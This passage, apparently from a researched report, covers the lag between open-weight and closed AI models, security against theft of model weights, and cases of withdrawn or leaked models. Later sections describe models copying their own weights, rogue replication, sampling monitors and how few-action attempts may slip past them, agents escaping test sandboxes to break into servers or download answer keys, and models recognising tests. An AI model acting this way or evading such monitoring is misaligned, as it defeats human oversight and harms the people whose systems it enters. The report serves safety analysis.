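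Results also vary by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old closed model overall but a four-month-old one at hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older and V4 Pro matched a model five months older. In a long simulated attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse. AISI treats such simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

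Evaluators can also fail to elicit a model's best performance. AISI did little to adapt its set-up to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without the answering instructions that Z.ai recommends. That difference could change the ranking in a subject where the leading models score within a few points of each other.

These estimates count from a closed model's release, but its developer has had the model for longer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They put the delay between Mythos, an Anthropic model, and its public relative Fable 5 at 114 days if Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026. If an open model matched Fable 5 four months after its release, the capability would have existed for nearly eight months.

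The headline lag also leaves out the hardware needed to run a copy, so the lag for an individual is much longer. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, explains that this estimate compares models running on professional hosts. Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship from July 2026, is a file of about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it uses at least 64 AI chips. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model of any size was three points behind the best closed one. The best open model that fits on one server was 10 points behind, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 points behind.

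News reports sometimes omit these distinctions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* repeated the figure as a general gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

| Source | What it compares with the best closed models | Lag in months |
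|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models, many subjects, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, many subjects, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 |
| Hindustan Times, on Ihle's analysis | Chinese models | 4–6 on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 overall, 4 at hacking |
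| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro at hacking | 4–7, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, 4.4–5.3 on Epoch AI's |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | Best open models, by length of task | 4.4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 at hacking | 6–7 |

The private tests and the stricter matching rule both suggest a lag of six months or more for general ability. The lags for hacking are no longer than the general ones, and they are better evidence about danger because hacking can do harm.

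### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks, none of which tested hacking, biology or any other dangerous ability. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Fable 5 on 12. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested K3's hacking ability and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the weights were due.

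One of their tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. Its 41 tasks use real flaws from after 2023 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target machine.

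The institutes also used The Last Ones, the simulated company network from AISI's earlier study. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* gives the exact ExploitBench average for the leading American models.

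| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3 was better at hacking than any other open-weight model the institutes had tested, but far worse than the best closed models. The institutes did not express this gap in months. They concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

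The average of 17 steps makes the model look less dangerous than its one complete attack does. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. But one success in ten attempts is also compatible with a true rate below 1% or above 40%, and on a real network failed attempts might alert someone.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or network attacks. The institutes had switched off the American models' filters to measure what the models could do, but the public versions have the filters on. The 44-point difference on ExploitBench is therefore a difference in ability, and someone who wanted help with an attack in July would have got less from the American models than their scores would indicate. Similarly, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions in CAISI's tests but none of ten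 exploit-building tasks.

The institutes called their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. The simulated network has no human defenders or defensive software, does not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and deliberately includes a route for the attacker.

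The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks and badly at hacking. If Moonshot trained it largely on answers from Claude, the training data would contain little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block those requests. This explanation is plausible, but GLM-5.2 doesn't fit it well. Anthropic also accuses that model's developer, Z.ai, of distilling Claude, yet CAISI found GLM-5.2 to be closer to the frontier at hacking than overall.

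### Cheaper training, distillation and chips

Other developers can catch up with fewer chips partly because training has become more efficient. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 calculations to train and scored 126 in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2 took a fifth as many and scored 146 in December 2025. Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of it with about an eleventh of the training computation, though Epoch AI labels its computation estimate for GPT-5 speculative. In November 2026 Z.ai claimed that a new design let GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size.

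More efficient methods keep lowering the price of any fixed capability, so if a model becomes dangerous at a certain level, more developers can afford to reach that level each year. These methods do not necessarily shorten the lag behind the leading developers, who also benefit from them and have more chips to use them on.

Distillation saves computing in another way, because a model that learns from Claude's answers benefits from training that Anthropic paid for. In a report of 10 September 2026, Anthropic accused at least seven Chinese developers of doing this secretly. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the details:

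- Operators linked to Alibaba made more than 151 million exchanges with Claude from May to July, through over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. A fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning, which became training data for Alibaba's Qwen models.
- Moonshot made over 23 million exchanges in the same months. It secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi.
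- DeepSeek made more than 12 million in two weeks of July, also by diverting its users' requests.
- Z.ai made over 3.4 million in June and July. It first tried to extract hacking ability from Fable, found the defences too strong, and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

Anthropic competes with these companies and is the only source for the numbers. Two days earlier, however, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused six Chinese developers of systematically distilling American models since 2024, as Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and attributes it to changes in the model's design.

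The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much distillation helps. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet Moonshot produced the best open-weight model of the summer. Distillation cannot begin until the imitator has access to the better model, so a developer can delay it by keeping the model internal.

Chips limit what a developer can do with either method. Moonshot rents its computing power, mostly abroad, and a person who knows its operations told Reuters that capacity in China could not make up for losing the foreign supply. Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, offers 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia's latest offers up to 50 quadrillion.

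### Whether the lag is growing

The lag has probably shortened over several years. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open developers took to match each era's first leading closed model. Open developers matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, after about 17 months, OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

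The result rests on only three cases and depends on which models are chosen. If GPT-5.2 represents the latest era, the figure is six months. Kimi K3 also scores above Fable 5 in their latest set of tests, although they still prefer Fable 5 for their own work. Even so, Aschenbrenner's 2024 prediction that open models would fall further behind looks wrong for the next two years. The evidence during 2026 was mixed. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, while AISI's range for hacking narrowed.

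In November 2026 there were signs that the lag might grow. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, said that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, that month but had missed the date. One person familiar with the matter attributed part of the delay to increasingly effective defences against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but a new American rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas datacenters could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

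Moonshot had been releasing a major model every six months. According to another of Reuters' sources, the company expects the interval to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas computing, and Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027. Defences against distillation have also slowed Moonshot. It has responded by distilling models from Google and Meta, so Anthropic and OpenAI cannot prevent distillation on their own.

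All of this comes from anonymous sources, but the evidence about distillation is better than the evidence about chips. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, too late to explain why a model due that month was already behind schedule. The rule's effects are still only predicted, and Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe. The account of the distillation defences describes delays that have already happened, and it fits Anthropic's claim that Z.ai gave up on Fable.

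Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's scale in July 2026. Each month without a stronger open model adds a month to that lag, so it would reach about 16 months if none appeared before Kimi K4 in mid-2027. It should stay well below that, because Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in the same week as the Reuters report.

By late November, according to Tom's Hardware, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, had 47. The gap had been three points at the start of September. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests since then, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones, so it is unclear how much of the increase is real. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag, previously three to six months, could grow to about nine, but gives no calculation.

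### From a lag to a date

The simplest forecast adds the lag to a closed model's release date. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so with a lag of four to eight months, an open equivalent would arrive between August and December. scaling01 instead extended the trend in Chinese models' scores on Epoch AI's scale and got a date of 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027.

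The central estimate is 11 months because Mythos Preview was a large jump, and a lag measured on past models does not measure how long a new jump takes to copy. AISI likewise warns that its lag of four to seven months does not predict when open models will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. The 11-month estimate also depends on a score for Mythos Preview that scaling01 had to infer, and on trends from before the November delays. Those delays make the later part of the range more likely.

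Choosing a different index can reverse the forecast. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones within about 11 to 15 months, but the November evidence gives little reason to expect that.

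Company leaders have been more confident. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that China would match the then-current frontier by early 2027. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, replied that it would not take that long. He said his company could match Fable before the first quarter, according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). The company will probably miss that date if he was counting on GLM-5.5.

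FutureSearch (2026) gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will top a major leaderboard for at least a quarter of the days in 2027, and a roughly 35–45% chance that one will top it briefly. An AI system appears to have produced the forecast, which offers little support for either number. Whether an open-weight model leads also matters less for control because, as Dickson argued, a dangerous model is still dangerous when better ones exist elsewhere.

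Every date of this kind depends on developers continuing to publish their best weights. Meta, whose Llama models once led the open field, kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, and Alibaba has done the same with its larger Qwen 4. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Musk's and Tang's predictions are about who can build a model, so they would come true even if the builder never released it.

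A developer usually loses sole possession of a capability long before an open model matches it. According to FutureSearch, the median lead at the top of the leaderboards has lasted about seven weeks before another model took over. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that most ideas about AI policy and safety presume a small number of companies, Anthropic among them, whose closed models offer a place to intervene. That presumption can still hold after a rival catches up, but not if the rival releases its model's weights.

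## Assessments and cases of stolen model weights

The lag measures how long other developers take to build or publish a capability, but a thief can skip that wait. Whether a forecaster can assume that closed weights will stay closed depends mainly on who tries to steal them. The assumption looks reasonable if only ordinary criminals try, but much less so if a powerful state makes the theft a priority.

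### RAND's five security levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and 14 senior employees of leading AI companies. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting model weights, based on which attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | RAND's comments |
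|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Stops only the most trivial attacks reliably |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest remaining risks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Experts disagreed about some of the details |
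| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Costs far more in productivity and convenience than lower levels |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | "Currently not possible" in 2024 |

RAND described systems at the first four security levels as likely to stop their attackers, but said only that someone could "plausibly" claim this of a system at the fifth level, SL5. It expected that a company would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5, and believed that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

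SL4 and SL5 address attacks by the same states but differ in how much those states want the weights. SL4 covers the kind of operation that a leading state can run more than 100 times a year, and SL5 covers the few to which it gives top priority. A developer may therefore need a higher security level as its models become more valuable, even if attackers have not become more skilled.

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25%, 6% and 0.4%, respectively. This calculation doesn't apply to an employee whose job already gives them access through several layers.

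The levels summarise expert judgement, and the experts agreed least about the highest ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company limits access to perhaps a few dozen people, which others thought unnecessary or impractical.

Two years later, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for the highest security level. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from the leading AI companies. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion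 and know things that the public will not learn for years.

The Task Force wants AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Its draft focuses on preparations that take a long time, such as constructing secure buildings and adding new features to chips. This is indirect evidence that no leading company had reached SL5 by March 2026, since the engineers involved would know if one had. Thiergart and colleagues were also unsure whether a private company could vet its staff well enough without government help.

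They have in mind a company that is close to fully automating AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. The protection might therefore arrive at the same time as the model that needs it, or a year later. It would also suit a model that does research inside the company better than one that serves customers, because the draft puts the weights on a network with no outside connections. RAND thought developers would need more research before they could serve customers from a model at SL5. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still described protection against top-tier adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

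### The attackers Anthropic does not claim to stop

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most such commitments are voluntary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) details which attackers the company's protections do not cover. Models under AI Safety Level 3, the company's stricter set of protections, should be safe from most attackers without state backing. Anthropic lists cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies among these attackers.

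It makes no such claim about three groups:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- roughly ten non-state groups that have resources like a state's and can develop new kinds of attack
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights

Anthropic admits that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more investment in security than it has made. This admission is more credible than Anthropic's claims of success because it goes against the company's interest.

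Anthropic counts insiders as "sophisticated" regardless of their skill if they have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can ask for temporary access. Its third level is not meant to stop these insiders, although they are the employees best placed to take the weights. RAND's SL3 has a similar name but is meant to stop disgruntled employees, among others. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company has roughly SL3 protection when China steals its model.

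Anthropic does have measures that make theft by an insider harder. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make copying a file of several terabytes slower and easier to notice. Anthropic says it has "attempted to broadly align" its programme with established security standards, which is a weaker claim than having passed an outside test. At SL3, RAND calls for attack exercises by a well-funded, elite external team. Published results from such an exercise would be better evidence than a company's list of its own controls.

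Copies of a closed model may also exist in several places. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own. Copies are therefore presumably stored in several companies' datacentres, and a thief needs to steal only the least protected one. Claude Gov, a version for national security work, runs in Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds. Its users need security clearances, which should reduce the risk of theft, but Anthropic did not monitor how they used it.

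### The known cases

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on the companies' defences and on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights. He warned that theft by China could wipe out America's lead in AI with one click, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

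Few cases of bad actors stealing model weights have come to light, Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of Reuters' story about the letters.

By 2024, RAND had counted one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its time, and arguably a second. It cited the leaks of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and of a model from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. Both were discovered because the files appeared online, so they provide little evidence about thefts in which the thief keeps the weights private.

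The American government's public accusations in autumn 2026 were about distillation, which copies no weights. They included the September warning covered in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. One of its five main findings is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted from American models". Theft of weights by China is not among the five findings, but the report also has a classified annex.

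### Why the short list is weak evidence

How much a forecaster should learn from the lack of known thefts depends on how likely the public is to hear of one. Let t be the chance, before looking at the news, that someone stole a particular model last year. Let d be the chance that the public would have heard about such a theft by now. If there has been no report, then

chance that someone stole it = t(1 − d) ÷ (1 − td)

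Suppose t is 20%. If the public would have heard about nine thefts in ten, the absence of a report lowers the chance of a theft to about 2%. If the public would have heard about only one in ten, the chance falls only to 18%.

If a thief published or sold the weights, the theft would very likely become public, because buyers and users would notice. The lack of reports is therefore decent evidence that no activist or criminal has taken a leading model and spread it. If a state stole the weights and kept them to itself, the chance of the theft becoming public is probably low. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also reports that most intrusions by such attackers go undiscovered for years.

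A delay of years in discovering a theft matters more for AI than for many other secrets. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months, then by the time a company discovers a theft two years later, anyone can use a model that matches the stolen one. It would be too late to correct a forecast that wrongly assumed the company held every copy.

Companies can also miss problems in their own defences. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second such report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. The classifiers block dangerous answers and do not guard the weights, but Anthropic ran them itself and had good reason to check them, and nobody was trying to hide the gap.

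A company that detects a theft may not want to announce it. The news could frighten customers and investors, and the government might want the theft kept secret while it investigates. Accusing a rival of distillation is easier, because the company can present itself as a victim without admitting that anyone got past its security. Full answers to Khanna's letters would reveal attempts the companies had detected but not disclosed, though not the ones they had missed.

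The forecaster also has to consider every developer with a comparable model. If each of the five companies that Khanna wrote to had a 5% chance per year (an invented figure) of losing its best model to a state, the chance that at least one lost its model within three years would be 54%. RAND similarly notes that its estimates of how likely an attack is to succeed describe a single operation, and that several attempts have a better chance than one.

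### How theft differs from release

Releasing a model's weights can raise the number of holders from one to thousands, while theft by a state may raise it only to two. If each holder has a 1% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one will rises from 1% to just under 2%. That figure would be too low if the second holder were less careful, and a state that stole a model to catch up would have reason to hurry. The state would also have large datacentres, so its failures could be far more severe than those of a hobbyist who downloaded the same weights.

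A secret theft can also lead the developer to make bad decisions. Suppose a developer believes it is six months ahead and plans to spend four of those months on safety work. If a rival state already has the model, the developer has no lead, but it will act as though it had one. Keeping the model internal does not remove this risk, because a thief could steal the model in the months between the end of training and release.

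*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the American government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, includes a scenario in which a state steals weights from an American developer. If governments know about such a theft, they can negotiate with the state, impose sanctions on it or threaten sabotage, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose. They lack these options against thousands of strangers who have copies of the weights.

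A stolen copy loses value as better models appear, unless the thief can improve it, which takes know-how as well as weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five security levels to this know-how, which is harder to protect because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads. Even a short conversation can pass some of it on. A state that stole a model and also learned how its developer planned to build the next one might keep up with the developer without a second theft.

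Theft can also lead to release, since a criminal might sell the weights or a state might lose its copy to another thief. A forecaster would then face the same problem as with an open-weight model, but several months earlier than the lag between closed and open-weight models suggests, because the stolen model would be a leading closed one.

### A model that copies its own weights

Thiergart and colleagues class a model that copies its own weights to outside hardware as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect the defences against states to help a great deal here too, since a limit on outgoing data slows a model as much as it slows a spy. The first draft of their standard contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned models.

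In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, considered AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, earn money, acquire hardware and make more copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to their doing this on a large scale. The argument depends on the models being capable enough to do each of these things.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested some of the skills a model would need to replicate itself, and models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests took place in controlled settings, and the institute cautioned that the results do not show that a model could replicate itself under real conditions. A model is also much less likely to complete the whole task than any one part of it. If replication required five separate skills and a model had a 60% chance of success with each, it would complete all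 five about 8% of the time.

Events in 2026 weakened the distinction between tests and real conditions for one of these skills, breaking into computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company was running them without their cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a mistake in an outside firm's set-up had left them connected to the internet. In a separate test, the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions. Moving several terabytes of weights out of a guarded datacentre and finding the hardware to run them is still much harder than breaking into someone else's computer.

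Anthropic treats self-copying as one of eight ways a model could sabotage its developer or others. In February it judged the overall risk of sabotage to be "very low but not negligible", largely because it did not believe that Opus 4.6 consistently pursued dangerous goals. It listed self-copying again in its risk report on Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered that model its best-aligned release up to then, although the model sometimes took concerning actions. By August, according to ai.rud.is, the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

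These ratings depend partly on tests of how the models behave, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, monitoring has to catch the bad behaviour that the test missed.

In February 2026 Anthropic described how it monitored Claude Code, the programming agent its staff use. For more than 90% of employees, a second model checked at least 10% of the agent's code changes and commands. In a pilot test, the second model caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks designed to be subtle. In practice it raised about 10,000 alarms a week. A third model removed common false alarms, and a researcher looked at summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not tested how many real attacks the third model might discard.

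Suppose the supervisor has an independent 10% chance of checking each action. It would then have an 88% chance of checking at least one action in an attempt that takes 20 suspicious actions, but only a 19% chance in an attempt that takes two. The monitoring also happens after the event, so staff might learn of a copy only after it had left. Other controls, such as the limits on outgoing data, would have to stop the copy from leaving.

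Opus 4.6 worked widely inside Anthropic, including on model training and security. A human employee with comparable access to the systems that process the weights would be among the people Anthropic does not claim to stop from stealing them. Anthropic's confidence about the model therefore depends heavily on the judgement that the model would not try to steal them.

If a model escaped, nobody would hold the escaped copy. The developer could not switch it off, and a government would have no thief to negotiate with or prosecute. An escape fits Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control more closely than theft by a state does, because a state would at least be trying to control its copy. The escaped model would still need a lot of hardware, and the owners of that hardware would probably be best placed to stop it, if they could recognise what they were running.

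## What has happened with withdrawn, leaked and openly released models

Whoever controls the computers a model runs on is usually best placed to stop it. For a closed model, that is the developer or its hosting partners, and two events in the summer of 2026 tested how well they could stop one. When attackers use a model that anyone can download, who is best placed to stop it depends on whose hardware they used, which investigators often don't know.

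### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model at the time, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a related model with tighter access restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the order.

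Anthropic had no practical way to enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched off both models for everyone within about a day. The rule was the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence to export the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, but RANE (2026) reported that the service would fall back to the older Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. Anthropic had withdrawn a model from what it described as hundreds of millions of people and then changed the service, and no customer could keep the old version running.

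Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a jailbreak. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The order gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. If Anthropic was right, the ability that worried the government was still available in other public models after this one was removed.

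Other developers also benefited from Fable 5's withdrawal. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the ban as evidence that customers cannot rely on American models. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order because it had taken the best models away from defenders.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government could ask each American developer of closed models separately, and each could comply because it controlled its own service. A similar request to Z.ai could not have restricted the copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded.

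### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). OpenAI had not asked the models to attack anyone, and holding every copy of them did not prevent the harm.

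OpenAI could still stop its own systems afterwards. On 18 August it said it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, Axios reported. It also kept its largest planned run of such training on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India.

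The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It could have shut the agents down at any point during the attack, but it did not yet know they were involved. Anthropic had an easier task in June, because the government had told it exactly which models to switch off.

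After closed models blocked part of its investigation, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for the forensic work and to review more than 17,000 actions, according to The Next Web. Fable 5 had been available again for only ten days when the attack began, and a defender who depended on it in late June would have had no access. Nobody could have withdrawn a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 during an investigation.

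### Copies that nobody can recall

In February 2023, Meta began offering the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted the files on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people who had already saved the files could still share them. That July, Meta itself published the weights of the successor, Llama 2. LLaMA was weak by the standards of 2026, so the case is better evidence of how copies spread than of how much damage they can do.

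Moonshot chose to give up control of Kimi K3 by publishing its weights. It went ahead even though UK AISI and CAISI had reported on 23 July 2026, four days before the planned release, that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Until the release, Moonshot could have delayed publication or added safeguards to every copy in use.

Fable 5 went offline over one disputed jailbreak, while Moonshot released Kimi K3 even though its safeguards had failed to prevent any hacking attempts. Openness explains only part of this difference. Fable 5 was also more capable, and the US Commerce Department could not simply order Moonshot, a Chinese company, to stop, even while Moonshot held the only copies.

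According to TechInformed, the release's licence allows people to use, modify and distribute the model, but some businesses that sell access to it must make a separate agreement with Moonshot. This gives the company some legal influence over large commercial hosts, but the conditions do not cover someone who runs the model only for internal use. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot later reduced the offensive hacking abilities of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. That makes the newer model less useful to attackers but does not change the July copies.

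In August, Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity research firm, said that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment. Frontier ran the test itself, using software that the UK's AI Security Institute gives away (Insurance Journal, 2026). Some reports described the environment as the institute's, but the institute did not run the test.

Frontier had been testing the model's defensive skills and had mistakenly left the internet connection open. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), Kimi K3 used the connection to download the test answers from GitHub, a site for sharing code. Forkast reports that it did not try to break into any outside system. "Escape" therefore overstates what happened, since cheating on a test through an open connection is much less alarming than breaking into another company.

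Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that the lack of guardrails made Kimi K3 a very good hacking model. This goes further than his evidence, since downloading an answer key takes little hacking skill, and Kimi K3 had done poorly when the two government institutes asked it to build attacks. His point that the model was already public is better supported. Frontier could end its own test, but if the same behaviour caused trouble elsewhere, everyone holding a copy would have to notice it and deal with it separately.

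Many people also run versions that someone else has altered. "Abliteration" is a way to remove a model's tendency to refuse requests. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated". The number of distinct models is probably much smaller, because people often upload the same model in several sizes and formats. A listing also doesn't show that anyone has used the model to do harm.

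The harm from image generators is better documented. Altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. Platforms can remove the files they host, and the police can pursue the people who use them, but only case by case.

### Attacks directed by DeepSeek models

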